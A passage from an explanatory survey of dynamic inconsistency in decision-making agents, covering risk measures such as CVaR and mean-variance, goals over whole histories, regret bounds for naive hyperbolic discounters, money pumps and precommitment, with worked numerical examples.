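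In the coin example, gambling adds 8 to the first term, half of the gamble's own variance of 16. It also raises the average on tails from 4 to 6, further from the 0 on heads, which adds 5 to the second term. The plan to gamble therefore has a mean of 3 and a variance of 17, while the plan to take the sure payment has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4. With λ = 0.1, the penalty for the extra 13 units of variance is 1.3, which is more than the gain of 1 in the mean, so the agent plans to take the sure payment. After tails, the gamble adds 2 to the mean and 16 to the variance, for a penalty of only 1.6, so the agent now prefers to gamble.

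The conflict can also go the other way. Suppose heads pays 20 instead of 0. Gambling after tails then raises the overall mean from 12 to 13. It also lowers the overall variance from 64 to 57, because it brings the average payment on tails closer to the payment on heads. The agent therefore plans to gamble, however much it dislikes variance. But if λ is 0.2, the gamble is worth only 6 − 0.2 × 16 = 2.8 once tails comes up, so the agent takes the sure 4.

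An investor who judges a portfolio by the mean and variance of final wealth has the same problem. On the poorer branch, after losses, extra risk with a good average return would narrow the gap between the branches. The initial plan therefore calls for more risk after losses than the investor will then want, and less after gains. In *Dynamic mean-variance asset allocation*, Basak and Chabakauri (2010) note that earlier work had either treated the investor as myopic or assumed a commitment to the initial policy. They derive the policy of an investor who cannot commit and who accounts for the later incentive to deviate.

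The mean-variance objective has another fault, which Rigter points out: improving every outcome can make a prospect look worse, because the variance may rise. With λ = 1, an even chance of 4 or nothing is worth 2 − 4 = −2, so the agent would rather get nothing for certain. CVaR doesn't have this fault. It is a coherent risk measure, which means it satisfies four conditions often taken as marks of rational risk assessment. Two of these are that a prospect that is better in every outcome is never riskier and that diversifying never adds risk. CVaR still makes the agent drop its plan, so the inconsistency doesn't come only from choosing a bad measure.

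### Planning for the worst case

Some agents don't know the probabilities they face, so they prepare for the worst of several possibilities. Iancu and colleagues give an example, adapted from earlier work, in which a process moves up or down twice. The chance of moving up is either 0.4 or 0.6, and it is the same for both moves. The agent pays 100 if the two moves differ and nothing if they are the same. It judges a prospect by the higher of its expected costs under the two probabilities.

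At the start, the chance that the moves will differ is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 under either probability, so the expected cost is 48. After an up move, the agent pays if the next move is down, so the worst case is a 0.4 chance of moving up, and the expected cost is 60. After a down move, the worst case is a 0.6 chance of moving up, and the expected cost is again 60.

Suppose the agent can pay 50 after the first move to settle the matter. At the start, its best plan is never to pay, because it rates that plan at 48, compared with 50 for always paying and a worst-case cost of 54 for paying after only one of the two first moves. But after either move, it prefers paying 50 to risking an expected 60. The agent is therefore certain to reject its plan, and it knows this before the process begins.

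The conflict arises because no single probability is the worst on both branches. At the start, the agent has to use one probability for the whole process, but each later self can use whichever probability is worse for its own branch.

CVaR works in the same way. Iancu and colleagues cite a theorem that every coherent risk measure is the worst expected value over some set of probability distributions. For CVaR over the worst 75 per cent, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 4/3 times as likely as it really is. Before the toss, the worst such distribution for the plan to gamble gives heads a probability of 2/3, the 2 a probability of 1/3 and the 10 a probability of 0. After tails, the probability of the 2 can rise only from 1/2 to 2/3, so the 10 still has a probability of 1/3.

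### The independence axiom

All these agents let their ranking of two options depend on what they would have received if the options had never come up. The independence axiom rules this out. Under the axiom, an agent that prefers prospect A to prospect B also prefers a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise to one that gives B with probability p and C otherwise, for any third prospect C and any p above 0. Haskell, Gupta and Shao (2024), in *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes*, list independence among the foundations of expected utility theory, in which an agent maximises the average of some measure of satisfaction.

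The coin example shows how CVaR violates the axiom. When heads pays 0, the agent plans to take the sure 4 on tails. When heads pays 20, the worst 75 per cent of outcomes includes the whole tails branch, and the agent plans to gamble because gambling has a CVaR of 10.67, against 9.33 for the sure 4. The agent ranks the same two options on tails differently because of a payment it would get only on heads.

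Any violation of this kind will make the agent abandon its plan in some environment, provided that the agent reapplies the same rule to the outcomes that are still possible. Suppose it prefers A to B, but prefers a gamble that gives B with probability p and C otherwise to one that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. In an environment where it gets C with probability 1 − p and otherwise chooses between A and B, it plans to choose B but takes A when the choice arrives. This cannot happen if the agent satisfies the axiom, because its ranking of A and B is then the same before and after the chance event.

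An agent can therefore be cautious without being inconsistent. Suppose it values a total reward of x at x/(1 + x), so that each extra unit adds less value, and maximises the average of this value. After tails, the sure 4 is worth 0.80 and the gamble 0.79. Before the toss, both plans are worth half as much, so their order is the same, and the agent plans to take the sure 4 and later does. To stay consistent when some rewards arrive earlier, it must keep counting them in x.

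### Consistent evaluations and consistent policies

Writers on risk use "time consistency" for two properties. The first concerns evaluations. Under Uğurlu's definition, a prospect that will be judged at least as risky as another at the next step, whatever happens in between, must also be judged at least as risky now. *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures* (Coache and Jaimungal, 2022) uses a version of this property to train programs to trade and to steer a robot around obstacles. The CVaR agent's evaluations lack this property. The agent rates the two plans equally after heads and rates gambling higher after tails, but before the toss it rates gambling lower.

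The second property, discussed so far, is that an optimal policy remains optimal for the later selves. Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues apply it to agents that maximise an average subject to a limit on risk in *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems* (2010). Suppose an agent must keep its chance of failure at or below 5 per cent. Before a coin toss, it can plan to accept a 10 per cent chance on tails and none on heads. If it applies the limit again after tails, the plan is no longer allowed. Carpentier and colleagues show that adding a constraint on probabilities can make an otherwise consistent problem inconsistent when the agent considers only the usual description of its current state.

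An optimal policy can be inconsistent even when the agent's evaluations are consistent. Shapiro and Ugurlu (2018) prove this in *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs* with an agent that minimises its highest possible cost, a measure that can be calculated in stages. In their example, chance leads to one of two branches, and the agent then chooses a number between 1 and 2. The cost is that number on the first branch and four times that number on the second. Choosing 1 on both branches is optimal, with a highest cost of 4. Choosing 2 on the first branch and 1 on the second is also optimal, because its highest cost is also 4. But if the first branch comes up, this second plan has a cost of 2 when the agent could have chosen a cost of 1.

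This conflict is milder than the one in the coin example, since the agent could have avoided it by starting with the other plan, which was also optimal. Shapiro and Ugurlu note that the conflict cannot arise if there is only one optimal plan, or if the measure used at each stage always changes when an outcome gets worse. CVaR does not meet the second condition because it leaves out the best outcomes.

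Whether a policy is consistent also depends on how the agent's later selves assess risk. For almost any plan, Shapiro and Li construct later risk measures under which it remains optimal, as long as no other plan is uniformly better. In the coin example, the agent would keep to the sure 4 if it judged its options after tails by the worst half of their outcomes. Whether this rule preserves the plan depends on what the agent would have received on heads. If heads paid 20, the agent would plan to gamble after tails, but a later self using the rule would take the sure 4.

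## Which goals over whole histories make an agent change its plan?

Some goals concern a whole course of events. For example, an agent may want to get the highest single reward it can, finish a set of tasks in the right order, or visit every room of a building equally often. Many such goals do not make an agent dynamically inconsistent, even though they are not sums of separate daily scores.

### A fixed score for complete histories

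Suppose an agent assigns a utility U(h) to every complete history h and ranks policies by their average utility. As long as the agent remembers its history and keeps the same U, it has no reason to drop an optimal plan. This holds for any function U, including one that depends on the order of events, the best moment, or whether two things ever happened together.

The argument is the one that made averages safe in the coin example. By time k the agent may have reached any of several histories hₖ, and at the start the value of a policy is

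E[U] = Σ P(hₖ) × E[U | hₖ], summed over those histories.

The agent's choices after reaching one of these histories affect only that history's term. If the later self ranked another continuation above the planned one, that continuation would also have raised the total, so the original plan would not have been optimal.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give another way to see this. They examine the computer scientist Richard Sutton's claim that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward. If the agent's preferences meet the standard axioms of expected utility, one can define the reward for an event t that follows history h as the change in utility it brings:

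r(t; h) = U(h followed by t) − U(h).

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, apart from a constant. A non-additive goal therefore becomes additive if each reward can depend on everything that came before it. But Bowling and colleagues note that the agent may need to remember everything that has happened to calculate such a reward.

### Scoring only what remains

The agent does drop its plan if its later self applies U to the remaining events as though they were a complete history. Suppose U is the highest single reward in a history. The agent will receive 6 on day 1, and on day 2 it will choose between a sure 5 and a gamble that pays 9 or 0 with equal probability.

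| How the agent scores the choice | Sure 5 | Gamble on 9 or 0 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting the 6 | 6 | 7.5 | gamble |
| Ignoring the 6 | 5 | 4.5 | sure 5 |

On day 0, the agent considers the highest reward it will get across both days. If it takes the 5, that will be 6. If it gambles, it will be 9 or 6, which averages 7.5, so the agent plans to gamble. On day 2, a later self that remembers the 6 makes the same comparison and gambles. But a later self that considers only rewards from now on takes the 5, even though this doesn't raise the agent's highest reward above 6.

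To avoid this mistake, the agent needs to remember only the highest reward so far. It can then score each new reward by how much it exceeds that record, or 0 if it doesn't. The 5 scores 0, while the gamble scores 3 or 0, an average of 1.5. This technique, called state augmentation, adds a summary of the past to what the agent conditions on, so that it can pursue the goal step by step.

Sliding discounting involves the same mistake, since each day the hyperbolic agent applies its formula as though its history had begun that morning.

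An agent can safely ignore the past only if the past never changes its ranking of what may follow. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh turned this property into an axiom called Memoryless: the agent prefers prospect A to prospect B exactly when it prefers "t, then A" to "t, then B", for every event t. Bowling and colleagues prove that an agent that maximises expected utility has this property when

U(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × U(h),

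where γ(t) is positive, and only then. The proof uses the fact that two utility functions rank all uncertain prospects alike exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Here the constant is the reward for t and the multiple is a discount factor. Lattimore and Hutter's test has the same form, since it requires each later set of weights to be a multiple of the first. But γ(t) may depend on what happens at t, so the formula allows more than exponential discounting.

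The highest-reward goal does not fit this formula. Neither does an example that Bowling and colleagues take from earlier work by Abel and others. In it, an agent has the same two actions available in two successive states and should choose a different one each time, so which action it should prefer in the second state depends on what it did in the first. No choice of r and γ produces this dependence, but an agent that remembers its last action can pursue the goal without conflict.

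### Goals that depend on the spread of possible histories

Memory is not enough when the agent scores the whole distribution over histories and that score cannot be written as an average of scores for individual histories. Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2020) study such goals in *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*. They describe a policy by how often the agent is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. An ordinary reward goal is the sum of these expected frequencies, each multiplied by a reward, while the goals they study are non-linear functions of the frequencies.

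For exploration, for example, an agent can maximise the entropy of its visits, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of expected visits that go to a given state. Entropy is highest when the shares are equal. Suppose there are two rooms, A and B, and the agent will visit one of them. If a fair coin lands heads, only A is open. If it lands tails, the agent may choose. With logarithms to base 2, the plans score as follows:

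| Plan for tails | Overall chance of A | Entropy before the toss | Entropy after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to B | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Pick a room at random | 0.75 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Go to A | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Before the toss, the best plan is to go to B on tails. After tails, an agent that recalculates the entropy from what can still happen prefers to pick a room at random.

Zhang and colleagues also consider an agent that imitates a demonstrator by matching the demonstrator's distribution of visits as closely as possible. They measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same. If the demonstrator visited the rooms equally often, the divergence is 1 minus the entropy of the imitator's visits, so the imitator drops its plan in the same way.

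The agent in this example already remembers everything that has happened to it. Going to B was the best plan because the agent would have visited A if the coin had landed heads, and that visit is not part of its history.

An agent that wants to spread its actual visits evenly over a long life can score each complete history by how even the visits were, so it stays consistent if it counts its visits as it goes. Zhang and colleagues use a different goal, which averages over the possible histories before calculating the entropy. By their measure, an agent that tosses a coin once to choose between two rooms and then stays in the chosen room forever gets the highest possible score, although it sees only one room in every history.

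The usual method, planning backwards from the last step, does not work for goals of this kind, so Zhang and colleagues search directly among policies, adjusting a policy's parameters to raise its score. They prove that a version of this search finds the best policy as judged from the start. A program that follows this policy without recalculating will not drop it, but the conflict appears if the program recalculates its best policy halfway through.

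### Machina's mother

*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) gives an example about fairness. A mother has one treat and two children. She does not mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply hand it to either of them. Once a child wins the toss, she must hand the treat to that child, which before the toss she liked less than tossing. If she applies the same preference again, she will toss again, and she will never hand over the treat as long as she has the coin.

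Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, discuss an older version by the economist Peter Diamond. They suggest that chances have diminishing marginal value, so a 50% chance of a good is worth more than half as much as the good itself. Suppose the mother values a chance p of either child getting the treat at √p. Giving the treat to one child outright is worth 1, and a fair toss is worth √0.5 + √0.5, or about 1.41. Once a child has won, handing over the treat is still worth 1 and another toss is still worth 1.41.

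Bradley and Stefánsson trace the conflict to two assumptions. Under what they call Consequentialism, a choice depends only on what can still happen, so the mother chooses after the toss as she would have if there had been no toss. Under Reduction, she values a plan only for the final outcomes it gives in each possible case. They point out that a person with preferences like hers who satisfies both assumptions will be dynamically inconsistent.

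One remedy is to count the toss as part of the outcome. The mother could give a utility of 1.41 to every history in which either child gets the treat after a fair toss, and 1 to every history in which a child gets it without a fair toss. This is a fixed utility over complete histories. A second toss would add nothing, so she can hand over the treat as planned. Bradley and Stefánsson leave open whether to redescribe outcomes like this or to give up the principle that two options are equally good if their results are equally good in every case. Machina defends agents who continue to take into account risks they have already run.

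The remedy works easily for the mother because the toss actually happened. In the two-room example, the agent's history would have to include a visit it would have made if the coin had landed heads.

### Three conditions for planning step by step

Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, ask when every remaining part of an optimal plan is itself optimal. The mathematician Richard Bellman called this the principle of optimality. Their agent assigns a return to each history and aggregates the uncertain return into one number, for example by averaging. At later times it scores only the return still to come. They give three conditions under which it can plan step by step:

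- *Dynamics (D)*: some summary of the history, which the agent can update at each step, contains everything from the past that helps to predict the next state.
- *Return (R)*: the return of a history combines one local return per step, by an operation such as adding or taking the maximum. Each local return depends on the past only through a summary that the agent can update.
- *Aggregation (A)*: aggregating in stages gives the same result as aggregating all at once (A1). If the agent already knows one part of the return, the aggregate of the whole depends only on that part and on the aggregate of the rest (A2).

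If all three hold, the agent can calculate the value of any policy one step at a time. To find the best policy this way, it also needs a guarantee that better later prospects never lower the current value. The conditions are sufficient, so a goal that fails one of them may still meet all three after being rewritten.

If the agent knows the probabilities, the complete history always works as a summary for Condition D, so the practical question is whether a shorter summary will do. The complete history can also work for Condition R if rewards are defined as changes in utility, as Bowling and colleagues define them. Averages of sums satisfy Condition A. Every fixed utility over histories therefore meets the three conditions in some form, although the summary may be very long.

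| Goal | Condition it fails when the agent scores only what remains | What the agent needs to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Highest single reward | A2 | the highest reward so far |
| Tasks in a set order | R, if rewards depend only on the current state | the stage it has reached |
| Average of a curved function of the total | usually A2 | the total so far |
| Entropy of expected visits, or a match to a target | A1 | its own history is not enough |
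| Fairness between chances | A1 | the toss, if it counts as part of the outcome |

The highest-reward goal satisfies R, because the maximum of a whole history is the maximum of its parts, but it fails A2. A sure 5 and an even gamble on 10 or 0 both average 5, but if the agent already has a 6, its highest reward will average 6 with the sure 5 and 8 with the gamble. The agent therefore can't rank the two options using only the average of what remains.

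For tasks whose steps must happen in a set order, Rosas and colleagues cite reward machines, a technique that adds a small automaton to the agent's state to record its progress. A machine for "fetch the key, then open the door" needs to record only whether the agent has fetched the key.

The cautious agent that values a total of x at x/(1 + x) took a sure 4 over an even gamble on 10 or 2. If it has already earned 5, the sure 4 brings the value of its total to 0.900, while the gamble brings it to 0.906 on average, so it should gamble. If it forgot the 5, it would take the sure 4. According to Rosas and colleagues, only exponential functions avoid this problem. With an exponential function, earlier rewards multiply the value of every later option by the same factor, so they can't change how the options rank.

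The entropy of expected visits fails A1. In the two-room example, the plan to go to B has an entropy of 0 after either heads or tails, but 1 before the toss. CVaR also fails A1, which is why its staged and direct figures differed. Agents that prepare for the worst of several probabilities need a related property called rectangularity, which requires the sets of probabilities they consider to fit together from one step to the next.

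State augmentation can make a plan possible without making the later self want to follow it. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses 0 or 1 to add to it. The agent maximises the mean of its total minus a penalty for variance. If the penalty is 4 times the variance, its best plan is to choose the opposite of what it received. The total is then always 1, which is worth 1, whereas always choosing 1 is worth 1.5 − 4 × 0.25 = 0.5. An agent with no memory can't follow this plan, and Bowling and colleagues propose augmenting the state.

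Memory lets the agent follow the plan, but the agent will abandon it if it receives 1 first and then applies its objective again. Both remaining options are certain, so neither has any variance, and the agent chooses another 1 for a total of 2. To keep to the plan, it would also need a fixed utility over histories, such as a penalty for any total other than 1. That utility would work in this environment, but it is not the mean-variance objective.

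### The sequential-consistency axiom

In an appendix, Bowling and colleagues propose an axiom that directly excludes goals like the mother's. Take any uncertain prospect C in which a history h may occur, and write C[h→A] for the same prospect with A in place of whatever followed h. The agent satisfies sequential consistency if

it prefers "h, then A" to "h, then B" exactly when it prefers C[h→A] to C[h→B].

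An agent is sequentially consistent if its ranking of two ways to continue after h is the same whether h is certain or only possible. The independence axiom implies this, because C[h→A] and C[h→B] differ only in what follows h. Sequential consistency is weaker than independence. A recursive risk measure can satisfy sequential consistency without maximising an average, provided that an improvement on one branch always raises the value of the whole.

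The mother violates the axiom. If the first child has certainly won, she prefers to toss again. But before the first toss, she prefers planning to hand over the treat to planning to toss again only if the first child wins. Tossing again in that case would make the children's chances 1/4 and 3/4, worth 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37, while handing over the treat keeps the value at 1.41. The agent with two rooms violates the axiom in the same way.

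Bowling and colleagues note that goals with a constraint on expected totals violate it too. For example, the agent that had to keep its chance of failure at or below 5 per cent could accept a 10 per cent chance of failure on tails only while heads was still possible.

They think sequential consistency is much harder to reject than independence, because what an agent should do now shouldn't depend on pasts that never happened. This won't be obvious to someone who thinks that a child who lost a fair coin toss has already had something of value.

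The axiom allows every fixed utility over histories, including the highest-reward goal. It also does not stop a later self from ignoring the past, because h is part of both options. Bowling and colleagues compare violations of the axiom to the reversal in which a person plans to wait for $110 and then takes $100. But a hyperbolic discounter who always measures delay from the first day satisfies the axiom and waits for the $110. The reversal occurs only if the person restarts the count. Excluding it takes a further requirement, such as the Memoryless axiom or a rule that later selves keep counting from the first day.

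## What does an agent lose if it does not foresee the conflict?

An agent whose objectives conflict may not know that they do. Economists call such an agent naive: it assumes, wrongly, that its later selves will carry out its present plan. At every step it does the following:

1. It works out the best plan for all the remaining steps by its present objective.
2. It carries out the first action of that plan.
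3. It observes the result, discards the rest of the plan and starts again.

Replanning does not harm a consistent agent, because its old plan is still among the best. A naive agent can end up following a course of action that was in none of its plans, as did the person who consumed 60, 33 and 17 of 110 units.

That person lost very little. Judged by the first day's weights, the loss is about the same as following the original plan with half a unit less to consume. Foresight would not have helped. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) cites Robert Pollak's finding that, when satisfaction is logarithmic, a naive agent consumes exactly what it would if it predicted its later choices. An agent with fixed weights of 1, 0.56 and 0.28 would also consume the same amounts.

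### Always stopping at the next step

In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, the naive agent never gets any reward. At each step it can stop and collect a reward, or continue and get nothing at that step. The reward for stopping is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. The agent has a receding horizon of two steps, the present one and the next.

At the first step, the agent can stop and collect 1/2, or continue and collect 2/3 by stopping at the second step. It continues, planning to stop there. At the second step, it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and continues again. The next reward is always slightly larger, so the agent always plans to stop one step later and never collects anything.

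An exponential agent stops at a finite date. With a discount factor of 0.9, stopping at steps 1, 2, 3 and 4 has a value at the start of 0.50, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.58, so the agent plans to stop at step 3 and does. Waiting from step t to the next step is better than stopping only if the discount factor is above 1 − 1/(t + 1)². This threshold rises towards 1, so any factor below 1 eventually falls below it. An agent with a factor of 0.999 stops at step 31.

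The two-step agent never stops because it values a reward one step away as much as an immediate one. A hyperbolic agent with weights of 1/(1 + delay) is also inconsistent, but it takes the reward of 1/2 immediately. Lattimore and Hutter think that serious problems of this kind are rare among game-playing programs with a receding horizon, presumably because few games have rewards like these.

A hyperbolic agent can put off a task forever if it gets a small reward for doing so. In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) simulated an agent that could take a reward of 4 at any step or forgo it for five steps to earn 1,000 on the sixth. With κ = 1.8, the hyperbolic agent planned at every step to take the small reward once more and then start working towards the large one. It never started, so it earned 792 over 200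 steps, whereas always working towards the large reward earned 33,000. The exponential agents always followed their plans, whatever their discount factor.

The simulation's numbers do not fit the discount formula printed in the paper. By that formula, over the agent's ten-step horizon, starting at once is worth about 101 and starting one step later about 90, so the agent should have started at once. With other numbers, the formula can produce endless delay. If κ is 1 and the large reward is 100, starting at once is worth 18.6, starting after one more small reward 19.6, and starting after two more 19.3. The agent plans to start at the next step, but there it makes the same calculation and puts the work off again.

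### A limit on the loss

The losses of a naive agent, one that does not foresee the conflict, range from almost nothing to everything it could have had. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, prove an upper limit on the loss that depends on how much the agent's weights change from step to step. They measure the loss by regret, which is the value of the best plan at the first step minus the value of what the naive agent does. Both values use the weights of the first step, and each reward is between 0 and 1.

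Number the steps from 1, and let Δₖ be the total difference between the weights that the agent uses at step k and those it uses at step k + 1:

Δₖ = |wₖ(k+1) − wₖ₊₁(k+1)| + |wₖ(k+2) − wₖ₊₁(k+2)| + …

Then

regret ≤ ε + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₜ₋₁,

where t is the first step from which all the remaining rewards, by the first step's weights, are worth at most ε under any policy. In words, the agent can't lose more than the sum of the successive changes in its weights, plus a remainder that its first self hardly cares about.

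The reasoning is as follows:

1. What the agent does from step t onwards changes the regret by at most ε, so only its behaviour before then matters.
2. Take the gap in value between the first plan and the agent's actual course. Recalculating this gap with the second step's weights changes it by at most Δ₁, because no reward is larger than 1.
3. By those weights, the second plan is at least as good as the rest of the first. Putting the second plan in place of the first therefore can't make the gap smaller.
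4. The same argument applies at each later step, adding Δ₂, Δ₃ and so on. At step t, the plan and the actual course have become the same, so no gap is left.

For the agent with a two-step horizon, each Δ is 1 because one new step enters the horizon each time. Its first self gives no weight to anything from step 3 onwards, so t is 3, ε is 0 and the bound is 2. The actual regret is 2/3, which is the reward it planned to collect at the second step.

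The weights need a common scale before one applies the bound, because multiplying all of one step's weights by the same number changes Δ but not the agent's choices. Without a common scale, an exponential agent that measures delay from the present would seem to change its weights at every step, although its regret is zero.

Small errors therefore cause only small losses. Suppose an exponential agent with a factor of 0.9 rounds its weights slightly differently each time, so that each Δ is 0.001. Over the first 100 steps, the Δs add up to 0.1, and everything after that is worth less than 0.001 to the agent's first self. The agent's maximum possible total is 10, so it loses at most about 1 per cent of that through rounding.

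The bound also covers programs that discount consistently but can only search N steps ahead. Each step brings one more weight within the search horizon, so the regret is at most the sum of the N weights just beyond the first horizon. With a discount factor of 0.9, this sum is about 2.3 for a 10-step search and 0.05 for a 50-step search, and it approaches zero as N grows.

If the differences don't shrink, they can add up. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of an agent that can start a job at any step before a deadline. Once started, the job gives a reward of almost 1 per step, and slightly more per step the later the agent starts. Each self gives full weight to every later step before the deadline but none to the present one. Waiting one step therefore seems to lose nothing and raises the reward per step slightly, so the agent waits until the deadline has passed. Each delay loses nearly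 1 by the first self's weights. With a deadline at step 12 and a suitable choice of rewards, the regret is 9.9 and the bound is 10.02. No general bound based only on these differences could be much lower.

### Paying to exchange a reward and paying again to reverse it

Besides missing rewards, the agent can lose money to a dealer. In the running example, suppose the agent holds a claim to the 10 on day 10. On day 0 it values the 15 on day 11 at 0.34 more than the 10, so it will pay up to 0.34 to exchange its claim for one to the 15. On day 10 it values the 10 at 2.5 more than the 15, so it will pay up to 2.5 to exchange them back. If the dealer charges 0.30 for the first exchange and 2 for the second, the agent ends up with its original claim to the 10 and has paid 2.30 in fees.

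Philosophers call this a money pump and usually illustrate it with preferences that form a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man with such preferences among three computers. He pays a dollar for each of three exchanges, ends up with the computer he started with, and will pay for the same three exchanges again. The hyperbolic agent's preference reverses only once for each pair of rewards, so the dealer needs a new pair for every round.

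An agent can lose in this way even if it doesn't discount. In the coin example, the agent that maximises the average of its worst 75 per cent of outcomes will pay up to 0.67 before the toss to replace the gamble it would face on tails with the sure 4. If tails comes up, it will pay up to 0.67 to get the gamble back.

### Does the pump show that the agent is irrational?

The pump depends on the agent's false belief about itself as well as on its weights, which weakens the argument, made by some economists and philosophers, that such losses show only exponential discounting is rational. If the agent knows that the dealer will return on day 10 and that it will accept, it knows on day 0 that the first exchange will not get it the 15. By its day-0 weights, making both exchanges is worth 0.91 − 0.30 − 2/11 = 0.43, while keeping its claim is worth 0.91, so it refuses. Its weights are still hyperbolic,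 and it would still pay up to 0.34 to exchange its claim for one to the 15 if the exchange could never be reversed.

It is also unclear which self made the mistake. Each self paid a fee it thought worth paying to get the option it ranked higher. In Strotz's family of brothers, one brother might pay to redirect the estate's income and the next might pay to change it back. The family would be poorer, but neither brother need have been irrational. The outcome is still bad for the agent, because its selves, unlike many relatives, share their money, and both would rather have the 10 without paying the fees. But this doesn't show that either self has the wrong weights, since the day-0 self could have avoided the loss by predicting the day-10 self correctly.

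Callender has argued both for and against the view that rational agents should discount exponentially. In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* (2018), he builds what he considers the best case for exponential discounting from a dominance argument and an assumption that discounting should not be arbitrary. He rejects this case and concludes that non-exponential discounting is often rational. In *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting* (2023), he concedes that the usual axiom behind exponential discounting has little intuitive force on its own, and tries to derive it from two more plausible normative premises.

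The agent's loss does not depend on the dealer knowing more about the world than the agent does. The dealer needs to know only how the agent discounts, and the agent could have worked out its own reversal on day 0. If the first offer stayed open until day 10, the naive agent would put off paying, because it values a fee of 0.30 due in ten days at only 0.03 now, and by day 10 it would no longer want the exchange. The dealer therefore has to withdraw the first offer on day 0 and make the second only after the agent's preference has reversed.

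The dealer must also have no competitors. *Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) proves that in a competitive market no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with, even if they are wrong about their own future behavior. If everyone can trade at the same known prices on both dates, an exchange and its reversal cancel out. An earlier version of the paper (Yariv and Laibson, 2004) adds that when trading is costly, such losses are plausible only for agents with inaccurate beliefs about what they will do. A market does not prevent the other kind of loss, in which an agent always plans to stop at the next step and so collects nothing, even if nobody is trying to exploit it.

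Laibson and Yariv's result requires preferences to be time separable, so that the satisfaction from consumption in one period does not depend on consumption in another. Without this, even an agent that predicts its later choices correctly can give up wealth. Selden and Wei adapt an example of theirs with three periods, in which the first self cares only about c₃, consumption in the last period, and the second self maximises

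ln(c₁ + αc₂ + c₃) + c₂, with α between 0 and 1.

Suppose α is 0.5, all prices are 1 and the agent has 0.8 to spend. If the first self leaves the second self all 0.8, the second self spends 0.6 on its own period and saves 0.2 for the last. If the first self leaves only 0.5, the second self saves all of it. Consuming the other 0.3 in the first period would raise c₁ and make the second self less willing to save, so the first self does best to throw the 0.3 away.

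## Can an agent hold itself to its first plan?

The self that throws away 0.3 is trying to change what its successor will do. An agent that foresees a conflict with its later selves can usually change their behavior while losing less, by removing some of their options or attaching penalties to the options it dislikes. Economists call this precommitment.

### Removing options and setting penalties

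In the running example, the agent plans on day 0 to wait for the 15, but on day 10 it values the 10 at 2.5 more than the 15. If it signs a contract on day 0 that charges it 3 for taking the 10, its day-10 self will wait and never pay the penalty. The same holds for any penalty above 2.5. A penalty of 2 is worse than none, because the day-10 self still takes the 10 and pays, keeping 8 rather than waiting for the 15, which it values at 7.5. The day-0 self values that outcome at 8/11, or 0.73, compared with 0.91 for taking the 10 without a contract.

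The agent also has to sign in time. It would accept the contract through day 8, be indifferent on day 9 and refuse on day 10. Strotz thought the United States Army exploited this when it gave volunteers a furlough as soon as they enlisted. The offer appealed to people who wanted the security of army life, but not right away.

Strotz found precommitment in many ordinary arrangements, such as insurance policies and Christmas savings clubs that paid too little interest to make sense otherwise. He took his own salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although he could have used the interest from being paid sooner. He expected people to regret such arrangements later, at least for a while, because a precommitment device is useful only if a later self will want to escape it.

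If a large enough penalty never has to be paid when all goes as expected, it is puzzling that people don't bind themselves more often. Strotz's explanation is that people are uncertain about what they will want and what opportunities they will have, so they will pay to keep some options open as well as to close others. Someone who has locked money away until day 11 can't use it for a hospital bill on day 10.

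### How much freedom to leave

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, work out how an agent should balance these two concerns. Their agent has a fixed sum to divide between consumption now, c, and savings for later, k. Before the time comes to spend, its first self ranks the possible arrangements by the expected value of

θU(c) + W(k),

where U and W measure the satisfaction from consumption and savings, and θ is how urgently the agent will need money now. The agent learns θ only when it is about to spend. Its spending self then maximises

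θU(c) + βW(k), with β below 1,

which is a form of quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Both selves agree that a more urgent need justifies more spending, but at any level of need the spending self wants to spend more than the first self would.

If an outsider could verify the need, θ, the agent could sign a contract specifying the right division for every case. Amador and colleagues assume that only the spending self knows θ, so the first self can only decide which divisions to leave available. It would leave just one if θ were certain, and all of them if β were 1.

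For example, suppose that the sum is 100, that both satisfactions are logarithms and that θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. The best device is then a minimum level of savings, above which the spending self can do as it likes. To set it, the first self finds the level of need θₚ for which

θₚ = β × E[θ | θ ≥ θₚ].

The minimum binds whenever the need is greater than θₚ. It equals the amount the first self would save if it knew only that the need was at least θₚ.

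| β | Minimum savings | How often the minimum binds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | never |
| 0.8 | 44.4 | 50% of cases |
| 0.6 | 48.3 | 86% of cases |
| 0.5 | 50 | always |

A minimum savings rule is a compromise, since it can make the agent save more than its first self wanted or still let it save less. When β is 0.8 and the need is greatest, the first self wants to save 40. The agent would save 34.8 if left free, but the rule makes it save 44.4. When the need is smallest, the first self wants to save 66.7, but the agent saves 61.5 and the rule has no effect.

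The restriction applies to urgent needs because the first self benefits least from allowing freedom there. A spending self with need θ chooses as the first self would if the need were θ/β. With a β of 0.8, a spending self whose need is 1.3 therefore chooses as the first self would for a need of about 1.6. Needs never go that high, so the first self would not make that choice in any circumstance and has no reason to allow it.

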